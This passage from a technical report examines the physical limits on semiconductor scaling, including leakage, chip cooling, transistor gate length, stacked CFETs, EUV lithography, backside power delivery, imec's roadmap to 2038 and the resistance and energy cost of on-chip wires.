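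Variation between transistors is a further difficulty for general-purpose chips. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, reported that manufacturing variation causes a tenfold spread in leakage, equivalent to about 100 millivolts of threshold voltage. Allowing for both the leakiest and the slowest chips about doubles the energy per operation. On-chip memory is affected most, because random differences between its very small transistors make stored bits unstable at low voltage.

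### Why leakage did not take over

Ho and colleagues report that leakage rose from about 0.01% of switching power when features measured 1 micrometre to about 10% at 100 nm. Leakage never became the larger part of a processor's power, although the industry's roadmap extended this trend in the early 2000s and predicted that it would by the end of the decade. A 2013 analysis found that most power still went into switching, and a 2014 design for a small machine-learning accelerator lost less than 2% of its energy to leakage.

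The forecast extrapolated leakage, which engineers can control. Leakage had grown because they kept lowering the threshold voltage to gain speed, and they stopped when the extra leakage outweighed the gain. Horowitz and colleagues treat the threshold as the result of an optimisation. Total power is lowest when leakage is about 30% of switching power, and any ratio from 20% to 100% raises the energy by less than a tenth. For a 90 nm inverter, the best threshold was 0.18 volts with a 1-volt supply and 0.32 volts with a 0.55-volt supply. It was higher at the lower supply because the circuit runs more slowly and so leaks for longer during each operation.

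New materials also helped. Electrons had begun to tunnel through the gate insulator, which leaked badly once it was less than about seven atoms thick, according to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). In 2007 manufacturers began using hafnium oxide, which lets a thicker layer give the gate the same control over the channel.

Chipmakers then changed the transistor's shape. In a flat transistor, the gate controls the channel only from above, so current can leak from source to drain through the silicon further down. In a fin transistor, the gate covers three sides of the channel. In a gate-all-around transistor, which the industry adopted with the 2 nm class, the gate completely surrounds thin sheets of silicon. Ho and colleagues illustrate the effect on leakage using the H100, which has 80 billion transistors. If each leaked like an older flat transistor,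 the chip would lose 520 watts to leakage. If each leaked like a fin transistor designed for very low power, the chip would lose about 0.01 watts. A real H100 leaks more than that because its transistors have to be fast, but the comparison shows how much the new shape can reduce leakage.

Fins and sheets bring the swing closer to 60 millivolts but not below it. Going lower requires a different kind of switch. *Dirac-source field-effect transistors as energy-efficient, high-performance electronic switches* describes a graphene and carbon-nanotube device that averaged 40 millivolts. The physics behind the forecast of runaway leakage was right, but the forecast was wrong because engineers avoided the leakage by no longer lowering threshold voltages. As a result, the supply voltage hardly fell.

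### Heat and how to remove it

An H100 dissipates up to 700 watts, and its main die measures 814 square millimetres. That is about 86 watts per square centimetre, or slightly less after subtracting the power used by the memory in the same package. This is an average, and the arithmetic units run hotter than the rest of the die. Newer packages combine several dies and draw kilowatts.

A chip runs hotter than its coolant by an amount proportional to the chip's power. One problem with a hot chip is that it leaks more current. At 100°C the ideal swing is 74 millivolts, compared with 60 at room temperature, so a transistor with a threshold of 0.3 volts leaks about ten times more. The extra leakage produces more heat.

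Fans can still cool an H100, but Nvidia's later Rubin platform relies entirely on liquid. The liquid flows through cold plates, metal blocks with internal channels that sit on top of the packaged chips. Hale (2026), in *Nvidia's direct-to-chip liquid cooling is a sustainability and a performance win*, gives its temperature as 45°C. Water that warm can shed its heat outdoors without refrigeration in most climates, which saves power, but it leaves a smaller gap between the coolant's temperature and the chip's limit. The cooling company Frore claims that its cold plate makes a Rubin processor 10°C cooler and up to 15% faster, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frore claims its LiquidJet can drop Nvidia Rubin GPU temperatures by 10°C*. This is a vendor's figure, but if it is even roughly right, heat limits Rubin's speed.

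Several layers of packaging separate a cold plate from the silicon and hold heat in. Microsoft's engineers bypassed these layers by etching cooling channels about as wide as a human hair into the back of the chip. Bolgar's *AI chips are getting hotter* reports that in laboratory tests from 2025, this method removed heat up to three times better than cold plates and cut the maximum temperature rise by 65%. The two results are consistent, because a chip whose temperature rises only 35% as much can dissipate nearly three times the power before it reaches the same temperature.

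A team at KAIST, a South Korean university, went much further in June 2026. 钛媒体's *芯片冷却，涌现大量“黑科技”* (2026), a Chinese survey of cooling methods, reports that room-temperature water flowing through channels inside the silicon kept a chip below 100°C at 2,000 watts per square centimetre. That is over 20 times the H100's average power density, at which the same channels would let the chip warm by only about 3°C. Engineers still have to show that such channels don't clog, leak or weaken the silicon over years of use. Even so, the result suggests that removing heat from a single layer of logic is a problem of engineering and cost, and is far from any physical limit. Better cooling lets a chip use more power, but apart from reducing leakage, it does little to lower the energy each operation uses.

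### Dark silicon

When a chip could hold more circuits than its cooling allowed to run, designers had to leave some off. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon. Suppose voltage and clock frequency stay fixed while scaling by k = 1.4 doubles the number of circuits in the same area. Each circuit then uses 1/1.4 as much power, so power per area rises by a factor of 1.4. Within the same heat budget, only 71% of the chip can be active. After four such generations, the share falls to a quarter.

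The alternative is to run everything more slowly at a lower voltage, which some call dim silicon. Dennard, Cai and Kumar projected that two generations of shrinking, from 65 nm to 32 nm, could put four times as many processors on a chip at the same total power, each 32% faster. A modest cut in voltage would be enough if manufacturers controlled the variation between transistors. Graphics processors and AI chips use a similar strategy, running thousands of arithmetic units at clock speeds well below those of a desktop processor.

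Recent nodes do better than the textbook case. N2 offers 30% less power at the same speed and about 15% more density, so power per area falls by about a fifth. If a customer takes the 15% extra speed instead of the power saving, power per area rises by 15%. The fraction of a modern chip that must stay dark therefore depends on how hard the designer drives the circuits and how much the cooling system costs.

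### Heat in stacked layers

Stacking two layers of logic makes heat harder to remove, because they share one cooled surface and heat from the far layer has to pass through the near one. If the cooling can handle 100 watts per square centimetre, the two layers can each dissipate an average of 50. The stack then has twice the transistors of a single layer but can do no more operations per second, unless the shorter wires between the layers reduce the energy per operation.

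In 2025 imec simulated a milder case, with four stacks of memory on top of a graphics processor instead of beside it. The processor reached 140.7°C under an AI training workload, but changes such as thinning out the layers of the memory stack, cooling it from both sides and slowing the processor brought the peak down to 70.8°C, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025). With the memory beside the processor and the same basic cooling, the peak was 69.1°C. Halving the clock frequency slowed training by 28%, according to TechRadar's *HBM-on-GPU set to power the next revolution in AI accelerators*. Training slowed by less than half presumably because the processor spends part of its time waiting for data. Memory gives off much less heat than logic, so a second layer of logic in the same place would be harder to cool.

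The evidence on heat in CFETs, which stack the two transistors of a pair, so far consists of projections. Tom's Hardware reports that imec expects heat per area to grow in proportion to the number of transistors, and heat to escape less easily. On imec's roadmap, the first generation with CFETs fits the same logic into 18% less area than the one before. If each circuit used as much power as before, that alone would raise power per area by 22%. Microsoft's engineers have suggested cooling each layer in a stack of chips by pumping liquid between the chips, around small pillars. Such a channel, the width of a hair, would not fit between the two halves of a CFET, which are only tens of nanometres apart.

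## How small transistors can get and how densely they can be packed

Chipmakers can raise density by making transistors smaller or by packing transistors of the same size more tightly. For decades they relied mainly on smaller transistors. But a transistor is much longer than its gate, and the distance from one gate to the next has almost stopped falling, even though gates themselves seem to have plenty of room to shrink. Gates in today's leading processes are 10 to 20 nm long, and estimates of the physical minimum run from about 0.5 to 3 nm. On imec's May 2026 roadmap, density still more than triples by 2038, mostly through tighter packing.

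### What stops the gate from shrinking

In a short channel, the drain's electric field pulls down the energy barrier that keeps the transistor off. The field's influence fades with distance, over what engineers call the natural length. For a thin channel this is roughly

ℓ = √( (ε_ch / ε_ins) × t_ch × t_ins / N )

Here t_ch and t_ins are the thicknesses of the channel and the gate insulator, ε_ch and ε_ins are their permittivities (a measure of how a material responds to an electric field), and N is the number of sides of the channel that the gate covers. The gate has to be several times longer than ℓ, or the transistor leaks a lot of current when it is off. Covering four sides of the channel instead of one halves ℓ, and so does making the channel a quarter as thick. Most changes to the transistor since 2010 have either covered more sides of the channel or made it thinner.

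Electrons can also tunnel through the barrier without having the energy to get over it. If the barrier has a uniform height E and a length L, the probability that an electron gets through is about

e^(−2L√(2mE)/ħ)

where m is the electron's effective mass in the material and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Take a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts, which at room temperature limits the current over the top to about one part in 100,000, and an effective mass a fifth of a free electron's, which is typical of silicon. With a 10 nm gate, about one electron in 80 billion tunnels through. With a 6 nm gate it is one in 3.5 million, and with a 3 nm gate one in 1,900. Tunnelling overtakes the current over the top at about 4.6 nm. Real barriers are rounded and thinner near the top, so the crossover comes at a somewhat greater length.

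*TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory* (Koch and Patel, 2025), a review of a 2024 conference on transistors, reports that engineers long thought silicon gates shorter than about 10 nm impractical. Intel showed a silicon transistor there with a 6 nm gate. It switched almost as sharply as the 60-millivolt limit allows, although the drain lowered the barrier about twice as much as in TSMC's N2 transistors. An earlier fin transistor with a 5 nm gate had performed very poorly. Intel's result shows that 10 nm is not a physical limit for silicon, but it comes from a laboratory device, and a product needs billions of transistors that all behave alike.

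The minimum gate length depends on how well the transistor must switch. A gate of about 0.5 nm would span a single unit of silicon's crystal structure, which repeats every 0.54 nm. The uncertainty principle gives a minimum of about 1.5 nm for a barrier as low as the Landauer limit, using the formula ħ/√(2mE) and the mass of a free electron. That switch would be useless, because thermal noise would overcome so low a barrier half the time. If at most one electron in 100,000 may tunnel through a 0.3-electronvolt barrier, the minimum is about 3 nm in a material whose electrons have half the effective mass of free ones. The minimum is longer in silicon, where electrons are lighter and tunnel more easily.

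Reaching even the lowest of these figures would make chips only moderately denser. The contacted poly pitch has to fit a gate, an insulating spacer on each side, and a metal contact to the source or drain. For example, the 48 nm pitch in imec's version of N2 could consist of a 15 nm gate, two 6 nm spacers and a 21 nm contact. Shortening the gate to 6 nm would reduce the pitch to 39 nm. Shortening it to 1 nm would reduce the pitch to 34 nm and make the chip 1.4 times denser.

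Spacers and contacts are also hard to shrink. A thinner spacer increases the capacitance between the gate and the contact, which makes the transistor slower and increases its energy use. A contact's resistance is inversely proportional to its area, so halving its length doubles the resistance. Current has to pass through two contacts as well as the channel, and when the channel is very short, the contacts can make up much of the total resistance. Metal laid directly on a semiconductor forms a barrier that electrons have trouble crossing. In silicon, manufacturers deal with this by heating the metal until it reacts with the surface to form a silicide, a highly conductive compound. The metal above also affects speed. According to Koch and Patel, TSMC redesigned the tungsten contacts to N2's gates, and that change alone made test circuits more than 6% faster.

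The last obstacle is random variation. Flat transistors had impurity atoms in the channel to set the threshold voltage. A channel designed to contain 45 of them typically has six or seven too many or too few, an error of about 15%. Designers of fin and nanosheet transistors largely avoid this by leaving out the impurities, but the channel's thickness still varies. A 5 nm sheet of silicon is about 37 layers of atoms thick. Confining electrons in a sheet of thickness t raises their energy in proportion to 1/t², which raises the threshold voltage. In this simple model, one missing layer shifts the threshold by about 1 millivolt in a 5 nm sheet and about 14 millivolts in a 2 nm sheet, enough to change the leakage by a factor of 1.7. On a chip with 100 billion transistors, the worst one lies nearly seven standard deviations from the average, so designers must allow for very rare cases.

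### From flat transistors to stacked ones

Replacing the flat channel with a fin let the gate control the channel from three sides instead of one. A fin also carries more current for the same area. But manufacturers can't make fins much taller, and fins placed too close together interfere with each other, according to Always Be Curious. Designers also have to add a whole fin to make a transistor stronger.

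In nanosheet (gate-all-around) transistors, the gate wraps around several stacked horizontal sheets of silicon. Designers can make the sheets wide for speed or narrow for low power. Nanosheet transistors are harder to make. Koch and Patel note that the undersides of the sheets are out of direct sight, so manufacturers have to build up the gate materials there almost one atomic layer at a time.

The gate already surrounds the channel on every side, so the next improvement is to reduce the space between transistors. A logic cell contains n-type and p-type transistors side by side, with gaps between them and between neighbouring cells. A forksheet transistor fills one of those gaps with a thin insulating wall and lets the sheets touch it. This saves width, but imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* explains that the gate then covers only three sides of each sheet and may lose control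 of a short channel. imec's latest version puts the wall at the cell's outer boundary. In simulations, it was easier to make than the earlier design and performed better. imec expects to need it for the A10 node, the last before transistors are stacked.

A CFET removes the gap between n-type and p-type transistors by stacking one on top of the other. Koch and Patel put the gain in density at about 1.5 times. Always Be Curious cites Intel experiments in which logic circuits shrank by 30 to 50%, which corresponds to a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. Two layers rarely double the density because the lower layer's contacts and wires also take up space.

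Building a CFET is difficult because the structure is twice as tall, and manufacturers have to make the upper transistor without damaging the lower one. At the 2024 conference, TSMC showed a working CFET inverter, with the two stacked transistors wired to each other. imec showed a functioning CFET with a contact to the lower transistor from the back of the wafer, according to its *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs*. Samsung and IBM proposed a stepped version with wider sheets at the bottom, which makes the lower contacts easier to form but reduces the area saved.

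In June 2026 IBM announced the largest demonstration so far, a stacked design called nanostack. IBM makes the two layers by bonding two wafers together, so each type of transistor can have a channel of the material that suits it best. IBM's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* reports roughly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, about twice the density of the 2 nm chip IBM showed in 2021. The article describes the new nodes as 0.7 nm wide but later explains that 0.7 nm is only the name of a generation. Futurum Group's *Look Past IBM's 0.7nm Label* puts production about five years away, which would be around 2031, slightly ahead of imec's date for CFETs.

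Stacking transistors saves area but doesn't reduce short-channel effects. imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* concludes that these effects will become a problem again even with CFETs, and that further scaling will require thinner channels. In a silicon sheet only 2 or 3 nm thick, electrons scatter off the rough surfaces and the threshold voltage varies from one transistor to the next. Researchers therefore want to replace silicon with two-dimensional materials, crystals that naturally form smooth sheets a few atoms thick. Molybdenum disulphide is the leading candidate for n-type transistors and tungsten diselenide for p-type ones. A single layer of either is about 0.65 nm thick. By the formula above, reducing the channel thickness to an eighth cuts the natural length to about a third, if the other terms stay the same.

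These materials are far from ready for production. Koch and Patel identify growth as the central problem. Most researchers grow the crystals on sapphire and transfer them to silicon by hand, which would never work for mass production. Samsung grew them directly on a wafer, but they stuck so poorly that the team had to build tiny clips to hold down the edges. Its test channels were 500 nm long. TSMC built a complete inverter and found that an ordinary chemical step, harmless to silicon, shifted the threshold voltage of transistors it had already made. Engineers also need a new way to make good contacts, because they can't form a silicide on a channel that contains no silicon. Intel's 6 nm silicon gate has made solving these problems less urgent, because manufacturers will keep using silicon as long as it works.

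### Printing smaller patterns

Chipmakers print their patterns by projecting light through or off a mask onto a light-sensitive coating called resist. The finest detail that one exposure can print is

R = k₁λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect. R is half the pitch, the width of one line in a row of evenly spaced lines and gaps. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the resist and the way the light strikes the mask. It can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

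The most advanced machines, all made by the Dutch company ASML, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Always Be Curious gives their resolution as 13 nm at an aperture of 0.33 and 8 nm at 0.55. Both correspond to a k₁ of about 0.32. The table applies the same value to a possible future machine with an aperture of 0.75.

| Numerical aperture | Half-pitch at k₁ = 0.32 | Pitch at k₁ = 0.32 | Smallest possible pitch (k₁ = 0.25) | Depth of focus, relative to 0.33 |
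|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 13 nm | 26 nm | 20 nm | 1 |
| 0.55 ("High NA") | 8 nm | 16 nm | 12 nm | 0.36 |
| 0.75 ("Hyper NA") | 6 nm | 12 nm | 9 nm | 0.19 |

The last column follows from the rule that depth of focus is roughly proportional to λ/NA². A higher NA gives a sharper image, but the image stays in focus through a much thinner layer, so the wafer has to be flatter and the resist thinner.

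The 22 nm wire pitch of imec's N2 falls between the comfortable and absolute limits of a 0.33 NA machine. High NA machines can reach the 12 to 16 nm pitch that imec expects for A3, though the lower end is close to their limit. A manufacturer can also go below these limits by splitting a pattern between two masks, each with every second line, and exposing the wafer twice. The formula therefore doesn't set a firm minimum on pitch, but the exposures must be aligned very accurately, and each extra one takes time and adds a chance of defects.

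High-NA machines can print only half as much area at once as earlier machines, because their optics shrink the image by different amounts in the two directions. *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) gives the maximum as 429 square millimetres, down from 858. Nvidia's H100, at 814 square millimetres, would have to be printed in two halves that match exactly along the seam. According to ASML (2026), Intel has developed ways to stitch the halves together and is promoting a mask twice as long, which would make stitching unnecessary.

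Intel began using High NA in volume production in 2026, for some layers of a laptop processor made on 18A. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reported in July that yields matched those of the older 0.33 NA machines. 18A doesn't need the higher resolution, so Intel is mostly practicing for later nodes. TSMC plans to do without High NA through 2029, largely because of its price, and has kept finding ways to get more out of its 0.33 NA machines. For N2, it found a way to print one dense wiring layer in a single exposure, which saved several masks.

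Random errors may prove harder to avoid than the limits of the optics. A photon of EUV light has about 14 times the energy of one at 193 nm, the previous wavelength, so the same dose contains about a fourteenth as many photons. At a dose of 40 millijoules per square centimetre, or about 27 photons per square nanometre, a contact hole 10 nm square receives about 2,700 photons. If the resist absorbs a fifth of them, the average hole absorbs 540, and chance makes this number vary by about 4% from hole to hole. Among 100 billion holes, the one that absorbs the fewest photons would get nearly 30% fewer than average. It might fail to open, which would make the transistor beneath it useless.

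Making the hole half as wide leaves a quarter of the photons and doubles the variation. Quadrupling the dose would undo this, but as Cutress points out, the machine would then spend longer on each part of the wafer and print fewer wafers per hour. High NA helps somewhat because it produces sharper edges, which move less when the dose fluctuates. Manufacturers can tolerate very few such errors. Koch and Patel report that an Nvidia presentation put the tolerable rate at less than one defect per trillion contacts or vertical connections. At one defect per trillion, about a quarter of chips with 300 billion of these features would have at least one defect.

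### Power from the back of the wafer

Power usually enters a chip from the top, and in an advanced chip it may pass through 15 or more layers of wiring to reach the transistors. Thin wires have high resistance, and modern chips draw large currents. A 700-watt chip at 0.7 volts draws 1,000 amperes, so a resistance of only 50 millionths of an ohm along the way would lower the voltage by 50 millivolts and waste 50 watts. The power wires also take up space that signal wires could use.

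Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the back of the wafer. Manufacturers thin the silicon until they can reach the transistors from behind, then build wide, low-resistance wires there. Intel's version, PowerVia, connects to the transistors' contacts. TSMC's Super Power Rail connects directly to the source and drain, which is harder to make but saves more area. imec expects manufacturers to move some signal wires to the back as well, starting with A14.

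TSMC's A16 process gives a good indication of how much backside power helps, because it is essentially N2P, an improved N2, with backside power and the same generation of transistor. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) lists 8 to 10% higher speed or 15 to 20% lower power, along with 7 to 10% higher density. The gains are useful, but a manufacturer can move the power wires to the back only once. The technique also makes chips more expensive, so TSMC is keeping front-side power for phone processors. imec considers backside power necessary for CFETs because the lower transistor is so hard to reach from the front.

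### imec's roadmap to 2038

imec's roadmap combines all of these steps into a single projection. The pitches and dates below are from Tom's Hardware and Always Be Curious. A track is the space for one horizontal wire, and engineers often give a cell's height as the number of tracks that fit across it.

| Node | Year | CPP (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Tracks | Cell area (nm²) | Density relative to N2 |
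|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 6 | 6,336 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5.5 | 5,175 | 1.22 |
| A10 | about 2030 | 42 | 98 | 5.5 | 4,116 | 1.54 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 4.5 | 3,360 | 1.89 |
| A5 | about 2035 | 42 | 64 | 4 | 2,688 | 2.36 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3 | 1,950 | 3.25 |

The cell area shrinks by a factor of about 3.2 over twelve years, so density grows by about 10% a year and doubles roughly every seven years. If density doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would grow 64-fold over the same period.

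The gates barely move closer together. CPP stays at 42 nm for three nodes in a row and falls by less than a fifth in total. Cell height falls by more than 60%, for two reasons. N2's 132 nm is six tracks of 22 nm each, and A3's 50 nm is three tracks of about 17 nm. The whole gain in density is thus the product of three factors:

- 2 from halving the number of tracks
- 1.32 from putting the tracks closer together
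- 1.23 from a smaller CPP

Closer tracks and gates alone would make chips 1.6 times denser, a rate that doubles density about every 17 years. Halving the number of tracks contributes more than both of those changes combined, but it depends on the new ways of arranging transistors and power wires. It is also hard to repeat, because another halving would leave a track and a half for all of a cell's inputs and outputs.

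CFETs arrive at A7, but that node is only 1.22 times denser than the one before, well below the 1.5 that Koch and Patel give for stacking. Most of the benefit comes later, as designers remove more tracks at A5 and A3. A manufacturer that found CFETs difficult would lose little by waiting. Tom's Hardware similarly notes that because CPP doesn't change at A7, chipmakers may or may not adopt CFETs there.

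The roadmap continues to A2 in about 2041, with CFETs whose channels are made of two-dimensional materials. Other projections are slower, such as a roadmap reported by Wccftech that puts A7 in 2034, A5 in 2036 and A3 in 2040. If its A3 had the same dimensions as imec's, density would double about every eight years.

### What TSMC and Intel plan

imec makes no commercial chips, so it can publish optimistic dates at little cost to itself. Manufacturers have customers who plan products around their announcements, and those announcements now extend to 2029.

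| TSMC process | Production | Compared with | Less power at the same speed | More speed at the same power | Density gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | 2027 | N2P | 15–20% | 8–10% | 1.07–1.10 (whole chip) |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | 25–30% | 10–15% | 1.23 (logic) |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | not disclosed | not disclosed | 1.06 (logic) |
| A12 | 2029 | A16 | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed |

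TSMC (2025) promised that A14 would have a logic density more than 20% above that of N2, which agrees closely with the 22% calculated from imec's cell areas. For a typical mix of logic, memory and analogue circuits, density is 1.2 times that of N2, partly because on-chip memory is harder to shrink than logic.

TSMC's schedule is slower, however. It planned to start volume production of N2 in late 2025 and expects to start A14 in late 2028. At 1.23 times every three years, density would double in ten years. A13 is A14 with every dimension reduced by about 3%, which saves 6% of the area, and TSMC designed it so that customers can move their A14 designs to it quickly (TSMC, 2026). From N2 to A13, density grows 1.3-fold in about four years, so the doubling time is still roughly ten years.

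For AI chips, the relevant TSMC processes are A16 and then A12, both of which have backside power. TSMC had earlier listed A16 for 2026. It says the process would be ready that year, but volume production will begin in 2027 because of its customers' schedules. Tom's Hardware expects A12 to improve on A16 by about as much as A14 improves on N2, which seems reasonable since A12 uses the same second-generation nanosheets as A14.

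TSMC's schedule for A14 has been stable since spring. *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors in July that A14 would enter commercial production in 2028. Trial production will start in 2027, according to *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* (Chen, 2026). TSMC repeated the schedule at a forum in Munich, according to *TSMC outlines advanced process roadmap through 2029* (Design & Reuse, 3 December 2026). Many customers may stay on the 2 nm platform until A14 arrives. N2U, a final version of N2 due in 2028, gives them a reason to stay because it runs existing designs with up to 10% less power, though it is only 2 to 3% denser.

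Intel's 14A is due at about the same time. Intel (2026) told investors in July that trial production for its own products would start in the second half of 2027, and that it had committed to high-volume production in 2028. *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) attributes that decision partly to strong demand for Intel's processors. Intel also promised that version 0.9 of the process design kit, the files customers need to design chips for a process, would be ready in October. It had reached that version by 3 November, according to *Intel 14A Chip Process Advances Toward Production With PDK 0.9* (Killian, 2026).

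Intel's schedule thus supports imec's date for this class of process. Matching imec's density would be harder for Intel because it starts with a larger cell. The denser version of 18A has a cell area of 8,000 square nanometres, which Intel would have to cut by 35% in one step to match imec's A14. Imec's own path from N2 needs a cut of only 18%.

### Earlier forecasts of the end

Engineers have often predicted that transistors would soon stop shrinking. In 1999 the American semiconductor industry's roadmap listed problems with "no known solutions" that had to be solved to meet the industry's goal of 100 nm features by 2005. Manufacturers solved them and went on to make much smaller features. Such cases have made people distrust predictions that shrinking will end, but more recent predictions have failed in a different way.

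*Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reports on white papers published that year for a new international roadmap. The engineers preparing the roadmap concluded that manufacturers could keep cutting the cost of chips by shrinking gate pitch (CPP), wire pitch and cell height together until about 2024, when they would run out of room for contacts. Gate length would stop shrinking at around 12 nm, because a shorter gate would lose control of the channel, and gate pitch would stop at 24 nm.

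The predictions were right about the causes. Gates are now 10 to 20 nm long, and contacts are a main reason why CPP has stalled. The predicted date was also fairly accurate, since TSMC's N3, which entered production in 2023, already had the 45 nm CPP that imec expects for A14. But CPP stalled at about twice the predicted 24 nm. That pitch would have left only 1 nm for both spacers beside a 12 nm gate and an 11 nm contact. The headline was also more drastic than the white papers, which predicted that stacked chips and new devices would keep improving performance, power and cost.

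A later edition of the same roadmap, in use by 2021, moved the end of shrinking to 2028. It predicted that wires would reach a half-pitch of 8 nm that year and then stop shrinking, because smaller transistors would no longer be useful. After that, density would grow only by stacking devices. imec now expects the same sequence, with CPP flat from about 2030 and stacked transistors from 2033. But it expects wires to reach a half-pitch of 8 nm only at the A5 node, around 2035, seven years later than the roadmap predicted.

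The 2017 forecast therefore overestimated how far dimensions would shrink, and the later one overestimated how quickly. imec's dates have also slipped. According to Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*, an earlier version of its roadmap had the first CFETs at A10 in 2028. The current version has them five years later, at A7. IBM's nanostack could reverse some of that delay if it reaches production on schedule. If A3 instead slipped by five years, to 2043, density would double only every ten years, the pace TSMC's plans already imply.

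## Wires and memory as limits

On imec's roadmap, the spacing of the closest wires falls from 22 nm at N2 to 12–16 nm at A3. Unlike a transistor, a wire gets slower when it shrinks, and the energy needed to send a bit a given distance hardly changes.

### Why thin wires are slow

A wire's resistance per unit of length is

r = ρ / (wh)

where ρ is the resistivity of the metal, w is the wire's width and h is its thickness. Halving both the width and the thickness quadruples the resistance. The capacitance per unit of length, c, stays about the same, because it depends mainly on the ratio of the wire's size to the gaps around it, and these shrink together. A signal takes roughly

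t ≈ 0.4 r c L²

to travel along a wire of length L. If everything on a chip shrinks by half, the wire between two neighbouring gates also becomes half as long. Its delay then stays the same while the transistors at either end get faster. A wire that crosses the whole chip keeps its length, so its delay quadruples.

Real wires do worse than this because resistivity also rises as wires narrow. Bulk copper has a resistivity of 1.68 microhm-centimetres, and its electrons travel about 40 nm between collisions. In a wire 11 nm wide, they hit the walls much sooner. They also scatter at the boundaries between the small crystals, or grains, that make up the metal, and narrower wires have smaller grains. *Epitaxial metals for interconnects beyond Cu* (2020) describes how this scattering makes resistance grow faster than it would from the smaller dimensions alone. Better manufacturing could remove only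 part of the increase. According to *Lower limits of line resistance in nanocrystalline Back End of Line* (2016), quantum confinement would make the resistance of very thin copper rise steeply even in a wire with smooth edges and no grain boundaries.

Copper also needs a liner to make it stick and to stop it from spreading into the insulator. *First principles evaluation of fcc ruthenium for use in advanced interconnects* (2020) assumes a liner of 2.3 nm on each side and 3 nm at the bottom. With that liner, copper fills only half the cross-section of a wire 11 nm wide and 22 nm tall, a size that would suit N2's pitch. It fills about a third at a 16 nm pitch and less than a fifth at 12 nm.

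Ruthenium is a leading candidate to replace copper in the thinnest wires. In bulk it has about four times copper's resistivity, but it needs little or no liner. *Thickness dependence of the resistivity of Platinum group metal thin films* (2017) explains that ruthenium's electrons also travel a shorter distance between collisions, which makes its resistivity less sensitive to nearby surfaces and grain boundaries. A 2020 calculation found that one crystal form of ruthenium could beat copper in wires narrower than about 21 nm, but it left out surface scattering and so underestimates the resistance of both metals.

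imec has since made ruthenium wires at a 16 nm pitch with an average resistance as low as 656 ohms per micrometre, according to New Electronics' *Imec demonstrates 16nm pitch Ru lines with record-low resistance* (2025). A copper wire of the same width, twice as tall as it is wide and with the liner described above, would have about 380 ohms per micrometre if copper kept its bulk resistivity. Scattering would have to raise that resistivity only 1.7-fold for ruthenium to win, and in a strip of copper 3.4 nm wide it would probably raise it much more.

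Even the ruthenium wires are useful only over short distances. At 656 ohms per micrometre, a signal takes about 5 picoseconds to travel 10 micrometres, 0.5 nanoseconds to travel 100 micrometres, and 50 nanoseconds to travel a millimetre. One cycle of the H100's clock lasts 0.55 nanoseconds. Designers therefore send longer connections through thicker wires in the upper layers. They also divide these connections with repeaters, which are inverters that restore the signal, so that the delay grows in proportion to the length instead of its square.

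Manufacturers make copper wires by cutting trenches in an insulator and filling them with metal. For ruthenium, imec deposits a whole layer of metal and etches away everything except the wires. imec's *The promise of semi-damascene for future interconnects* explains that this allows taller wires, which have less resistance but more capacitance between them. To offset the added capacitance, imec would leave air in the gaps between the wires. imec intends the method for A7 and later nodes, so from about 2033. TSMC is working on a new liner for copper, new metals with air gaps, and graphene with other atoms inserted between its layers, according to SemiWiki.

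### The energy of moving a bit

As with transistors, less resistance makes a wire faster but saves no switching energy. At 2 picofarads per centimetre, a millimetre of wire has a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads. Charging and discharging it at 0.7 volts uses

0.2 pF × (0.7 V)² ≈ 0.1 picojoules (pJ)

This is the energy used in a full cycle. In a stream of random bits, the wire changes state for half the bits, and each change uses half that energy. The average is therefore about 0.025 pJ per bit, not counting the repeaters.

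Ho and colleagues found about the same wire capacitance in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022, and the 2022 roadmap projected no decrease over the following 15 years. Spacing the wires further apart would lower the capacitance but make the chip less dense. A better insulator could reduce it at most about fourfold, because silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, has a dielectric constant of about 4 and a vacuum has a constant of 1. Manufacturers have already achieved part of this reduction with materials whose constants are below 3. Going further is hard because such materials are often too brittle to survive the rest of manufacturing, and air gaps also weaken the structure.

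Ho and colleagues also collected published estimates of the energy that various operations use. The table compares these with the energy used by the millimetre of wire above, and gives the energy needed to move a whole 16-bit number.

| Operation | Energy | Energy for a 16-bit number | Relative to one 16-bit operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | 0.15 pJ | 0.15 pJ | 1 |
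| Moving a bit 1 mm (full cycle) | 0.1 pJ | 1.6 pJ | about 10 |
| Sending a bit across a chip | 0.6 pJ | 9.6 pJ | 64 |
| Reading a bit from DRAM, the main memory | about 5 pJ | 80 pJ | about 530 |
| Sending a bit off the chip | 1–10 pJ | 16–160 pJ | 110–1,100 |

These are rough figures, but the differences between them are large. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second on 700 watts, or 0.7 pJ for each operation. If the arithmetic itself takes 0.15 pJ, nearly four fifths of the energy goes elsewhere, into moving data, memory, control circuits and leakage. Arithmetic circuits that used no energy at all would make the chip only about 1.3 times as efficient. (Whether physics requires wires to cost this much is part of the dispute over Cannell's claim.)

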